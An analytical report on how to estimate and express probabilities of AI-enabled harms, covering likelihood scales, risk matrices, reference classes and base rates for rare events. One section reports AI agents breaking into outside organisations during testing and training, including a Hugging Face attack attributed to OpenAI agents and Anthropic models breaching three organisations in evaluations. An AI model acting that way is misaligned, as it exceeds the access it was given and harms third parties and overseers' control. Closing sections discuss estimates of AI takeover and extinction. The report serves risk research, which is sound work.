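Of the seven sources of disagreement, assessors' different use of the scale looks the easiest to fix. An organiser can give everyone the same steps, define each one in numbers, and put a familiar event beside it to help anyone unsure how likely 1 in 5,000 is. This works only if the steps have a clear meaning and the familiar events are as likely as the scale's designers suppose.

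### What people mean by "likely"

In March 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year should be considered a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, tells the story in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). When a State Department official asked him what the phrase meant, Kent said odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what odds they had in mind. The lowest answer was 20 to 80 and the highest was 80 to 20.

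Kent wanted analysts to give likelihood words fixed meanings, with "probable" at about 75% and "almost certainly not" at about 7%. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) later defined "very likely" as above 90% and "very unlikely" as below 10%. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por tested how 223 volunteers read sentences from the panel's reports. The volunteers took the words to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the definitions allow, and their readings differed a lot, partly according to their views on climate change. Printing the numeric range beside the word brought their readings closer to the definitions. Budescu and colleagues found the same pattern in 2014 in samples from 24 countries.

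Readers interpret likelihood terms more accurately when the numerical range appears right beside the term. Bonnie Wintle and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, gave 924 people statements that used the American intelligence agencies' official likelihood terms. Without any definitions, 32% of readings fell within the official range. With the range in brackets after the term, 66% did, though this was the best format and a third of readings were still wrong. Putting the same definitions one click away, or in a box that appeared under the mouse pointer, made no substantial difference, so a glossary at the back of a risk report probably does little either.

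Words are least useful for rare harms. The lowest term on the American intelligence scale, "remote" or "almost no chance", covers 1% to 5%, so an assessor who answers the $200 million question with 0.1% has no word to use. European drug labels have words for smaller probabilities, such as "rare" for between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. Peter Knapp, Theo Raynor and Dianne Berry (2004) told 120 heart patients about a possible side effect of their medicine, describing it to some as "rare" and to others as having a 0.04% chance. The first group estimated the risk at 18% on average. The second group's average was much closer, at 2.1%, but still about fifty times too high.

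These experiments measured whether readers understood what a writer meant. A panel that writes "very unlikely (less than 10%)" will be misunderstood less often, but its estimate may still be inaccurate.

### A likelihood scale built for AI

Wisakanto and colleagues designed a scale specifically for harms from advanced AI as part of their framework, PRA (probabilistic risk assessment) for AI, which comes as a spreadsheet workbook. An assessor writes out a scenario, chooses its severity and likelihood levels, and looks up the pair in a table that gives a risk level from 0 to 9. For complicated scenarios, the assessor first estimates the likelihood of each step and combines the estimates.

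The likelihood levels run from LL-8, for anything more probable than 1 in 10, down to LL-1, for 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million. Each is ten times less likely than the one above. Below them, LL-0 is for events that are impossible or nearly so. There are six harm severity levels (HSL), each defined by several kinds of damage:

| Severity level | Deaths, at least | Damage, at least | Some of the examples |
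|---|---|---|---|
| HSL-1, marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10 million | A bad multi-car crash, a $20 million theft |
| HSL-2, tragic | 20 | $200 million | A plane crash, a $500 million scam |
| HSL-3, severe | 700 | $7 billion | The September 11 attacks, Hurricane Katrina |
| HSL-4, devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion | The Iraq War, Brexit |
| HSL-5, extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | The Second World War |
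| HSL-6, globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion | A third world war |

The death thresholds come from multiplying successive Fibonacci numbers and rounding: 21, then 21 × 34 = 714, then 714 × 55 = 39,270, and so on. Wisakanto and colleagues justify the accelerating steps on the grounds that AI harms could cascade through society, but the particular numbers are a convention.

Two entries in the severity table look like misprints. The table starts HSL-4 at $40 billion in damage, but most of its damage thresholds equal about $10 million per death, which would make this one $400 billion. Hurricane Katrina did well over $40 billion in damage, so the printed figure would put it at HSL-4, but it is listed at HSL-3. In the jobs row, HSL-4 requires 12 million people out of work for a year, while HSL-5 requires only 15,000.

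The risk levels are as follows:

| | HSL-1 | HSL-2 | HSL-3 | HSL-4 | HSL-5 | HSL-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LL-8 (1 in 10 to 1 in 1) | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| LL-7 (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| LL-6 (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| LL-5 (1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| LL-4 (1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
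| LL-3 (1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| LL-2 (1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| LL-1 (1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| LL-0 (below 1 in 1 trillion) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The $200 million question starts at the lower bound of HSL-2. An assessor who gives the attack a 2% chance chooses LL-7 and gets risk level 5. One who says 0.5% chooses LL-6 and gets risk level 4, and one who says 0.05% gets risk level 3. Because the question covers any attack of $200 million or more, a careful assessor would add a second entry for attacks above $7 billion, which belong at HSL-3. If the assessor who said 2% thinks 0.2 percentage points of that is for attacks above $7 billion, the second entry also comes out at risk level 5.

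Bands like these make assessors look more alike than they are. Two people who estimate 2% and 9% differ by a factor of 4.5, but both record LL-7. Bands can also exaggerate small differences, since estimates of 0.9% and 1.1% fall in different levels. An organiser who wants to measure spread should therefore collect the underlying number as well as the band.

The same level number can also mean different things on different scales. The severity scale in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, has examples for each level too, but its level 1 means a financial loss of less than $10,000, while level 1 in Wisakanto and colleagues' framework starts at $10 million.

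The framework's overview page, PRA for AI's *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems*, mentions "reference materials for assessor calibration", but reading reference materials does not give assessors practice with feedback. Outside experts who reviewed the framework suggested adding calibration exercises for assessors to complete before an assessment. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that assessors may anchor on the examples and categories provided, and so overlook unconventional or hard-to-imagine risks. They also acknowledge that people have trouble telling one low probability from another. They report no experiment on whether the scales make assessors more consistent or accurate, and describe the workbook as undergoing initial user testing.

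### Checking the reference examples

Each likelihood level has two reference examples. Some have exact probabilities. *Heuristic example of Likelihood calculation* gives the chance of being dealt a royal flush as about 1 in 650,000, since four of the 2,598,960 possible five-card poker hands are royal flushes. Other examples depend on sports records or medical statistics and can only be approximate. The last column shows each example's level.

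| Listed at | Reference example | Approximate probability | Belongs at |
|---|---|---|---|
| LL-8 | Rolling a 6 with one die | 1 in 6 | LL-8 |
| LL-8 | A major league baseball player hitting a home run in a given at-bat | 1 in 30 | **LL-7** |
| LL-7 | Seven heads in a row | 1 in 128 | **LL-6** |
| LL-7 | A professional basketball player making 14 free throws in a row | 1 in 32 | LL-7 |
| LL-6 | Two sixes on two dice, three times in a row | 1 in 46,656 | **LL-4** |
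| LL-6 | A mediocre bowler bowling a perfect game | 1 in 60,000 or less | **LL-4 or lower** |
| LL-5 | A natural pregnancy producing triplets | 1 in 8,000 | LL-5 |
| LL-5 | A straight flush in poker | 1 in 72,193 | **LL-4** |
| LL-4 | A random person having albinism | 1 in 20,000 | LL-4 |
| LL-4 | Four of a kind in poker | 1 in 4,165 | **LL-5** |
| LL-3 | A royal flush in poker | 1 in 649,740 | LL-3 |
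| LL-3 | An amateur golfer making a hole-in-one in a single game | 1 in 3,000 | **LL-5** |
| LL-2 | A random person being struck by lightning in a given year | 1 in 1.2 million (US) | LL-2 |
| LL-2 | Twenty heads in a row | 1 in 1,048,576 | LL-2 |
| LL-1 | An asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs hitting Earth in a given year | 1 in 100 million | LL-1, just |
| LL-1 | Winning a major lottery jackpot with one ticket | 1 in 292 million (Powerball) | **No level** |
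| LL-0 | Something provably impossible | 0 | LL-0 |
| LL-0 | Building a perpetual motion machine | 0 | LL-0 |

Eight of the eighteen examples are in the wrong place. Four of these (the coins, the double sixes and two of the poker hands) are arithmetic errors, and the two poker hands would be right if swapped. The other four rest on rougher figures. The basketball entry assumes that a professional makes about 78% of free throws. The bowling entry assumes strikes on 40% of attempts, but a bowler would need a strike rate of at least 56% to belong at LL-6, which is too high for a mediocre bowler. The usual estimate for an average golfer is one hole-in-one per 12,500 attempts at a short hole, and most courses have about four short holes. Some smaller lotteries fit LL-1, but the biggest American ones don't. Worldwide estimates of lightning strikes are well above the American rate, so even that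 entry may be too low for a "random" person.

Six of the eight misplaced examples are less likely than the level they are assigned to. An assessor who thinks an attack is about as likely as rolling double sixes three times in a row, and looks for the matching level, would write LL-6, which means at least 0.1%. The probability of that roll is actually 0.002%. If the whole panel did the same, its members would agree perfectly, but their estimates would all be too high by a factor of about fifty or more.

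The scale also has a gap of four orders of magnitude between LL-1, whose lower limit is 1 in 100 million, and LL-0, whose upper limit is 1 in a trillion. The gap matters most for the worst harms. An assessor who puts the chance of a global catastrophe at 1 in a billion has to round up to LL-1, which gives it risk level 6, or down to LL-0, which gives it risk level 0.

The project's pages list no corrections to these errors. Wisakanto and colleagues' page for the paper offers only the April 2025 preprint. The newest workbook in PRA for AI's release schedule is version 0.9.1-alpha, from November 2024, and the next version is listed only as "expected June 2025". All the errors would be easy to fix, and a designer could avoid most of them by choosing examples whose probabilities anyone can calculate.

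### Per attempt or per year

A less obvious problem is that the examples give probabilities in different units: per roll, per pregnancy, per ticket, per round of golf and per person per year. The note to the likelihood table defines the levels as odds per attempt, but under the instructions, assessors estimate the probability of a harm during the whole assessment period, which might be one year or five. These two probabilities are the same for a single roll of a die but very different for cybercrime.

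Suppose each attempted attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $200 million in damage, and criminals make 50,000 independent attempts in a year. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9999^50,000 = 99.3%

This harm lies on the border between LL-4 and LL-5 when its likelihood is estimated per attempt, but at the very top of LL-8 when it is estimated per year. The change raises its risk level at HSL-2 from 2 or 3 to 5. An assessor who believes the yearly chance is 1% must believe that each of the 50,000 attempts has a chance of about 1 in 5 million. Two assessors with identical beliefs could therefore give estimates that differ by a factor of 50,000 because one answered per attempt and the other per year.

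The attempts would not be independent, because many would use the same models against the same defences. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a common defence stops every attempt, and a 50% chance that each attempt succeeds with probability 1 in 5,000. The average chance per attempt is still 1 in 10,000, but the chance of at least one success in the year is now only about 50%. An assessor who converts from attempts to years therefore has to consider what the attempts have in common.

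*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) describes the same problem in European law. A harm can look improbable if the event is "this interaction causes harm" and probable if it is "some interaction causes harm this year". A minor harm that happens often across the population may therefore count as low-risk or high-risk, depending on which event the assessor considers. The paper also notes that when assessors are unsure of the probability itself, a cautious one may report the upper end of the plausible range, while one who wants to avoid unnecessary regulation may report the lower end. If both believe the range is 0.2% to 5%, the first writes LL-7 and the second LL-6. Wisakanto and colleagues lean towards caution by keeping the highest estimate that remains after a team's discussion.

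Nuclear regulators avoid confusion about units by including the unit in the threshold. The American benchmark is a chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, according to *Quantitative AI risk assessment*. Readers can therefore calculate that 400 independent reactors, each exactly at the limit, would have about a 4% chance of at least one such accident in a year. An AI scale could do the same by attaching "per year, anywhere in the world" or "per attempt" to every level and using only examples in that unit.

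### Whether comparisons help people judge small probabilities

Even correct reference examples might not help, because people struggle to feel the difference between very small probabilities. In *Making Low Probabilities Useful* (2001), Howard Kunreuther, Nathan Novemsky and Daniel Kahneman told people that a chemical plant had a 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1 million or 1 in 10 million chance of a deadly accident. People who saw only one of these figures judged the plant about equally safe whichever figure they saw. Brief comparisons with other risks did not change this. People began to distinguish between the plants only when they could compare them with fuller descriptions of other risks, such as driving on roads of differing danger. A line such as "being dealt four of a kind in poker" therefore probably gives too little detail to help much.

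Other evidence is more favourable. A risk ladder is a vertical scale marked with levels of risk, usually with comparisons beside them. Carmen Keller, Michael Siegrist and Vivianne Visschers (2009) showed 257 members of the public a ladder for radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses. Some saw a version that compared each level with the risk from smoking, and others saw one without the comparison. People who were good with numbers and people who were not could both generally tell low, medium and high risks apart when they had the comparison, but the less numerate did much worse without it. Professional risk assessors are presumably more like the numerate group, which had less to gain from the comparison.

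Ladders can also mislead. Peter Sandman, Neil Weinstein and Paul Miller (1994) found that the same risk seemed more threatening when it appeared higher up the ladder. An attack with a 0.5% chance is third from the top of Wisakanto and colleagues' nine levels, but would be near the bottom of a scale from 0% to 100%.

In all these studies, people reacted to a probability that somebody else had given them, but assessors have the harder job of producing one. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked people to estimate how many Americans die each year from various causes, and gave them one true figure to start from. Some learned that 50,000 died in motor vehicle accidents, and others that 1,000 died by electrocution. The electrocution group gave lower estimates for the other causes, though both groups ranked the causes in much the same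 order. This suggests that an organiser could raise or lower a panel's estimates just by choosing which correct examples to print.

The format of the answer has a similar effect. In *Judged Lethality* (1983), Baruch Fischhoff and Donald MacGregor asked how deadly various illnesses were in four arithmetically equivalent ways. For influenza, the average answer ranged from 6 to 511 deaths per 100,000 cases, depending on how the question was put. The recorded figure was about 1. The millionfold drop in the public's extinction estimates when the question switched to odds looks like an extreme case of the same effect.

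Logarithmic scales leave room to mark small probabilities, which crowd together at the left end of a scale from 0% to 100%. Steven Woloshin, Lisa Schwartz and colleagues (2000) designed a scale for medical surveys with a drawing of a magnifying glass that enlarges the part below 1% and shows it in logarithmic steps. But assessors who have no idea how likely an event is may still pick the middle of the scale, which is 50% on a percentage scale and LL-4, or less than 1 in 10,000, on Wisakanto and colleagues' scale. There is little direct evidence on whether experts give more accurate probabilities for rare events when they use logarithmic scales.

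### The case against risk matrices

A risk matrix is a table that rates a risk by how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Such tables are common well beyond AI research. In *3. Threshold assessment*, the Australian government's Digital Transformation Agency gives officials a matrix for assessing planned uses of AI. Officials choose a likelihood and a consequence for each category of risk, then read the severity of the risk from the matrix. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox argued that these tables can make decisions worse.

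One of Cox's objections to risk matrices is their poor resolution. He calculated that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously rank less than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, because so many different hazards share a rating. In Wisakanto and colleagues' table, a $200 million attack gets risk level 5 whether its probability is 1.1% or 99%. Across all cells marked 5, the expected loss (probability times damage) ranges from $2 million to about $35 billion.

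Cox also showed that a matrix can rank two hazards in the wrong order. For example, a 50% chance of an attack that costs $6 billion has an expected loss of $3 billion, while a 2% chance of one that costs $8 billion has an expected loss of $160 million. Yet the table puts the first at risk level 5 (LL-8, HSL-2) and the second at risk level 6 (LL-7, HSL-3). This happens because moving up one severity level can multiply the damage by 35 or barely increase it, and the table usually adds one point in either case.

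Such reversals are most likely when severe harms are rarer than mild ones, as they usually are. Cox gives the example of a two-by-two matrix in which likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1 and count as "high" above 0.5. The matrix rates a hazard with two low scores as low risk and a hazard with one high score as medium risk. Suppose every hazard's likelihood and severity add up to 0.75. A hazard with 0.375 for each is rated low risk and has an expected loss of 0.14, while one with a likelihood of 0.6 and a severity of 0.15 is rated medium risk and has an expected loss of 0.09. Every medium-risk hazard in this set has a smaller expected loss than every low-risk one, so ranking them at random would be better than using the matrix, which Cox called "worse than useless".

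He also objects that a rating leaves out the cost of reducing each risk, so a manager can't use it to decide where to spend money. His last objection is that when a hazard's consequences are uncertain, assessors have to decide for themselves whether to rate the typical case or the worst one. Wisakanto and colleagues partly address this problem by allowing several pairs of levels for one scenario, but they report only the highest risk level, so adding scenarios can raise the result but never lower it.

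Multiplying scores instead of looking them up doesn't solve the problem. One AI provider scores each hazard from 1 to 64 by multiplying likelihood, severity and "observability", according to a passage quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Suppose each score runs from 1 to 4 and each step in likelihood or severity stands for a factor of ten. A hazard with 2 for both then has the same product as one with 4 and 1, although the second has ten times the expected loss, so scores that stand for factors of ten should be added instead.

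Defenders of matrices have replied in two ways. E. S. Levine's *Improving Risk Matrices* (2012) proposed logarithmic steps on both axes. If every step on either axis multiplies the value by the same factor, hazards with equal expected losses lie along diagonals, and a designer can draw the categories to match. Some errors remain at the edges of the cells, but they are much smaller. Wisakanto and colleagues already use such steps for likelihood but not for severity, though someone who thinks catastrophes deserve more weight than their expected loss might prefer unequal steps. The risk consultant Julian Talbot has instead argued that a matrix mainly helps people discuss risks and sort them roughly, and that the realistic alternative is often unaided judgement. This is a fair defence of using a matrix to start a discussion, but a weak one if a release decision depends on the difference between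 a 5 and a 6.

Assessors may disagree about where a hazard belongs in a risk matrix. In *Further Thoughts on the Utility of Risk Matrices*, David Ball and John Watt (2013) had people use a matrix to rate hazards in travel and public leisure activities. Their ratings of the same hazard differed enormously, and remained far apart after long reflection and learning. Ball and Watt attributed the differences to people's beliefs and worldviews, which a better-designed matrix would not change.

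## Reference classes and base rates for harms with little history

Assessors can use a likelihood scale to express a probability, but they first have to estimate it, and the obvious starting point is the record of similar events. For many AI-enabled harms that record is short, and for some it is empty, so assessors have to decide which events are similar enough to count and how much evidence an empty record provides.

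### The outside view

In the 1970s, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was working with a team on a school textbook about judgement. Everyone on the team, including its curriculum expert, privately estimated that they would finish in about two years, but the book took another eight. After they had made their estimates, Kahneman asked the expert how other teams had fared with similar projects. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. He had known this when he made his own estimate, which was as optimistic as everyone else's.

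Kahneman and Amos Tversky analysed this kind of error in 1979. People who take the "inside view" forecast from the details of the case, such as the plan, the team and the obstacles they foresee. People who take the "outside view" start from what happened in a group of comparable cases, the reference class. Dan Lovallo and Kahneman recommended the outside view to business executives in 2003, and *From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes how planners can apply it to public works. Planners collect past projects of the same type, work out how far each exceeded its budget, and raise the new estimate accordingly.

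Planners put the basic cost of a tram line in Edinburgh at £255 million. Based on overruns in comparable projects, they needed a budget of about £357 million for an even chance of staying within it, and about £400 million for an 80% chance. The city eventually spent £776 million on a tram network that was shorter than planned. The plans had changed so much by then that the comparison is loose, but it shows that a correction based on past cases can be too small.

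Britain made reference class forecasting compulsory for large government projects in 2003, after a review for the Treasury found that 50 earlier projects had cost an average of 38% more than planned. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) found an average overrun of 5% among 39 large transport projects approved after the change. Of these, 62% finished within budget, against a target of 50%. In the United States, where planners used other methods, 53% of 68 projects finished within budget, against a target of 70%.

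The average error fell a lot after the correction, which seems to have removed most of the bias. Errors on individual projects still varied widely, from 58% under budget to 176% over. The before-and-after comparison is imperfect because the earlier projects were of several kinds and the later figures leave out any that were cancelled.

*Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 61 articles and found that the method usually, but not always, beat conventional estimates. Icelandic road planners had little to gain from it because their estimates were already good. Among 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank, the method would have stopped some loss-making dams, but also some worthwhile ones. The choice of reference class also matters, because average overruns vary widely between types of project. Past research puts the average at 40% for railways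 and 157% for the Olympic Games, and across 25 types of project the averages range from 1% to 238%.

Forecasters in tournaments also learn to start from base rates, but assessors of AI-enabled harms have a harder job than those forecasters or the planners. A planner can estimate a railway's cost from the costs of 40 finished ones, but 40 years without a catastrophe give an assessor only 40 zeros from which to estimate how likely one is.

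### Why no class is the right one

Any event belongs to many classes. The attack in the $200 million question would be a cyberattack, a crime for profit, a misuse of AI and an event of the late 2020s, and each class has its own past frequency. *The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek, 2007) argues that more data would not remove this difficulty. Frequentists face it most obviously. They define an event's probability as its frequency within a class, so they have to accept that one event has as many probabilities as it has classes.

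Hájek thinks that people who treat probability as a degree of belief escape the reference class problem only if their theory provides no guidance. If any consistent set of beliefs is acceptable, an assessor may start from 0.1% or from 50%, and nobody can explain why either number should guide a decision. If the theory requires beliefs to fit observed frequencies, the assessor still faces the problem of choosing which frequencies to use.

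Hájek answers that probabilities are fundamentally conditional. The attack has no single probability, only a probability given that it is a crime for profit, or given that it involves AI, and these can differ without contradiction. This removes the need to decide which probability is the real one, but he concedes that it doesn't settle which one to act on.

Narrowing a reference class by adding characteristics to its definition makes its cases more similar to the new one, but leaves fewer of them, so the base rate is less reliable. Cantarelli and colleagues describe the same trade-off in project planning.

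### Six steps and a worked example

An assessor cannot avoid the choice of class, but can make it openly, and before knowing which class gives the most convenient answer. A workable procedure is:

1. List several reference classes before looking up any of their rates.
2. For each class, count the events and the exposure, meaning the years, systems or attempts in which an event could have happened.
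3. Divide the events by the exposure.
4. Write down how the new case differs from the past ones.
5. Adjust the rate for each difference, with a reason.
6. Report the range across the classes along with any preferred figure.

For the $200 million question, the broadest useful class is probably criminal cyberattacks that cost at least $200 million, with or without AI. Four attacks on companies from 2021 to 2025 clearly belong in it. UnitedHealth reported costs of about $3 billion from the 2024 attack on its subsidiary Change Healthcare. The consultancy Anderson Economic Group estimated that the attack on CDK Global the same year cost American car dealers about $1 billion. Marks & Spencer expected to lose about £300 million in profit from an attack in 2025, and the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit, estimated that the attack on Jaguar Land Rover that year cost £1.9 billion.

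The count of four is a minimum. It leaves out cryptocurrency thefts, some of which were larger than $200 million, and the 2023 MOVEit campaign, in which one gang used a single software flaw to steal data from more than 2,000 organisations. An assessor could count that campaign as one attack or as thousands.

If such attacks occur independently at an average rate of r per year, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−r).

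| Reference class | Events | Exposure | Rate | Chance of at least one in 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal attacks of $200 million or more, 2021–2025 | 4 | 5 years | 0.8 a year | 55% |
| The same, 2024–2025 only | 4 | 2 years | 2 a year | 86% |
| American ransomware attacks reported to the FBI, 2024 | 2 | 3,156 complaints | 1 in 1,578 per complaint | Depends on the number of attacks |
| Criminal attacks of $200 million or more publicly tied to a general-purpose model | 0 | About 4 years | Unclear | Unclear |

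The second row shows why the list should come first. An assessor who has seen that all four attacks happened in 2024 and 2025 can argue that the older years are out of date. That argument may be right, but it is suspiciously easy to make once the dates are known.

The question differs from the first class mainly because it counts only attacks in which criminals used a general-purpose model. Nobody knows what share of large attacks that is. If the share next year is between 10% and 50% (invented numbers), the rate falls from 0.8 to between 0.08 and 0.4 a year, and the chance of at least one such attack is between 8% and 33%.

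The empty class in the last row helps narrow the estimate. If criminals had used a model in half of all large attacks, the chance that none of the four involved one would be only 0.5^4, or 6%. If they had used one in 10% of attacks, the chance would be 66%. The empty class therefore favours the lower share, but only if investigators would have noticed that a model was used. Criminals may also use models more next year than they did in 2024. An assessor could reasonably report a range of 8% to 33%, with a best estimate of about 15%.

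This calculation also helps in judging other people's answers. An assessor who says 0.1% is assuming a rate of about 0.001 a year, which means either that criminals use a model in only one of every 800 large attacks or that investigators almost never discover its use. The assessor may have been thinking of uplift, which people usually estimate for single steps of an attack.

### What an empty record is worth

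Suppose the only available class is the empty one: almost four years since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, with no $200 million criminal attack that anyone has publicly tied to a general-purpose model. Dividing zero by four gives a rate of 0%, which nobody should believe. Statisticians have two standard rules for this situation. If an event has happened in k of n periods, its probability in the next period is

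Laplace's rule: (k + 1) / (n + 2)

Jeffreys' rule: (k + ½) / (n + 1)

With no events in four years, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 1/6, or 16.7%, for an event in the next year, and Jeffreys' rule gives 0.5/5, or 10%. The results differ because Laplace treated every yearly probability between 0% and 100% as equally plausible beforehand, while Jeffreys put more weight on probabilities near 0% or 100%.

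An assessor can also ask how high the yearly probability could be before four years without an event would be very surprising. If it were 53%, the chance of four such years would be 0.47^4, or about 5%, so 53% is the 95% upper bound. Four years is too short a record to exclude a probability that high with much confidence, but the bound does not mean that the probability is likely to be near 53%.

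Now count the same record as 48 quiet months. Laplace's rule gives 1/50 for the next month. If that month is quiet too, the rule gives 1/51 for the following one, and so on, so the chance of twelve more quiet months is

49/50 × 50/51 × … × 60/61 = 49/61 = 80.3%

and the chance of an event within the year is 19.7%.

| Rule | Record counted as 4 years | Record counted as 48 months |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 16.7% | 19.7% |
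| Jeffreys | 10.0% | 10.5% |
| 95% upper bound | 52.7% | 52.7% |

Laplace's rule gives different answers in the two columns, from the same record, because assuming that every probability is equally plausible means something different for months than for years. Before any data, the yearly version implies a 50% chance of an event in the first year, and the monthly version implies 12/13, or 92%. So the rule does not express pure ignorance, although people often use it as if it did. After four years without an event, the two estimates fall to 16.7% and 19.7%, which is close enough for most purposes. After only one year without an event, they would still be 33% and 48%. The upper bound is the same in both columns because it uses no starting assumption.

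The start date usually matters more than the unit. The first major internet worm spread in 1988, and an assessor who counts 38 event-free years from then gets 2.5% from Laplace's rule. But for most of those years criminals had no general-purpose models to use, so there was no exposure to count. An assessor who thinks only the past year's models are capable enough to matter has one year of exposure and gets 33%.

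Neither Laplace's rule nor Jeffreys' can produce a very small probability from a short record. Laplace's reaches 1% only after 98 event-free years, and Jeffreys' after 49. An assessor who gives a lower figure after four years may well be right, but the figure has to rest on other evidence, such as a broader reference class that does contain events or knowledge of what holds criminals back.

### How an empty class filled up in 2026

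A record can also be empty because nobody has reported the events. An assessor searching public sources at the start of July 2026 would have found few or no cases of AI agents breaking into an outside organisation during testing or training. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed an attack on its systems. OpenAI later concluded in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) that its own agents had probably carried out the attack. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April, according to the Anadolu Agency. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident.

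That makes five incidents, but other counts are just as defensible. Counting developers with at least one incident gives two. The number is much larger if each agent counts separately, because METR, a testing organisation, found that about 700 took part in the Hugging Face attack alone. The total also grows if the class includes agents that reached outside systems without breaking in. OpenAI reported in September, for example, that one of its agents had queried an outside chatbot during training.

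The rate also depends on the exposure. Five incidents between January and September come to about seven a year, but to about eleven a year if counting starts in April, when the first one happened. Assessors who start counting at the first event will get a rate that is too high. For a decision about the next test, the rate per test run would be more useful, but developers would have to publish how many runs they carried out. To use invented figures, five incidents would be 1 in 2,000 if there were 10,000 runs and 1 in 200,000 if there were a million.

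All these counts depend on what developers look for and choose to publish. Someone counting months without incidents in June 2026 would have included April, even though Anthropic's incidents had already begun by then. A developer that does not investigate, or does not publish, looks the same as one that has had no incidents, and the most open developers can end up with the worst records.

Public incident databases have similar limits. The AI Incident Database, which relies mostly on news reports, recorded 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than the year before, according to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*. Some of that increase is presumably real, but journalists were also writing far more about AI, and more people were using it. The database does not measure use, so it cannot show whether AI systems became more dangerous per user.

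The agents' break-ins do not count towards the $200 million question, which concerns criminals. But the four years without an event on that question are also only years without a *publicly known* event. Suppose investigators detect AI use in half of the attacks that involve it (another invented figure). The four-year record then provides only as much evidence as two years with full detection, and the 95% upper bound rises from 53% to 78%.

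### The argument that extinction has no reference class

For the most extreme harm, some critics think assessors should not offer policymakers a number at all. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, make the best-known case for this. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A government that limits people's freedom because of a risk owes them a justification that does not rest on beliefs they can reasonably reject.
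2. A forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways: by past frequencies, by a reliable theory, or by a record of accurate forecasts.
3. No past events resemble extinction from AI closely enough to supply a frequency.
4. No theory of technology and politics is reliable enough to supply one either.
5. Nobody can measure how good forecasters are at judging such events.
6. Estimates of extinction risk from AI therefore should not guide policy.

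They acknowledge that the third premise is a matter of degree, since no reference class is perfect. An insurer's risk estimates for a driver might differ by 20% depending on the data it chooses, which is good enough for insurance. Finding a good reference class is harder for geopolitical events, and harder still for extinction from AI. They argue that past animal extinctions and industrial revolutions provide no evidence about whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

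Asteroids are their exception to the fourth premise. No asteroid has hit humanity hard enough to threaten extinction, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and understand how frequency falls as size increases. They can extrapolate from this pattern to impacts that nobody has seen because an asteroid strike is a purely physical process.

The fifth premise rests on a thought experiment in which two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one of them never reports a probability below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show with 95% confidence that the other forecaster is better under the logarithmic score, and around a trillion under the Brier score. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate every small risk and still have an excellent record.

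This calculation makes the problem look worse than it has to be, because the two forecasters answer different questions, most of them about events that are not rare. Luck on those questions hides the difference between the forecasters. If both answered the same questions, and every question were about an event with a true probability below 1%, roughly a thousand questions would be enough to tell them apart under the logarithmic score. An organiser could conceivably collect that many about accidents, crimes and outages. But none would be about extinction, so the premise still holds there unless skill carries over from one kind of rare event to another.

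### Attempts to build the classes anyway

Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, addresses the third premise by collecting reference classes for extinction caused by superhuman AI. The figures below cover the first fifty years after such a system arrives. Each average gives more weight to the comparisons Freitas-Groff finds more convincing.

| Reference class | Average | Highest estimate in the class |
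|---|---|---|
| Other suspected extinction threats, such as asteroids and engineered pandemics | 0.005% | 0.056% |
| Species wiped out by the arrival of a more capable species | 6.7% | 67% |
| Past inventions that seemed threatening | 3.9% | 6.3% |
| Serious defects in products such as cars and medicines | 2.3% | 58.5% |
| AI systems to date | 0.07% | 0.10% |

Freitas-Groff arrives at a range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. The ordinary weighted average across the classes is about 4%, but a geometric average, which gives very small estimates more influence, is about 0.03%.

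An assessor can get very different estimates from the same fossil evidence by choosing different reference classes. About half of all species of large animals died out after humans arrived, so one estimate in the second row is 50%. But humans are one of eight living species of great ape, and the other seven don't appear to have wiped anything out. If the class is "the arrival of a great ape", the rate is one eighth of 50%, or 6.25%. If it is "the arrival of a primate", of which there are about 450 species, the rate is 0.11%, lower than the first estimate by a factor of 450.

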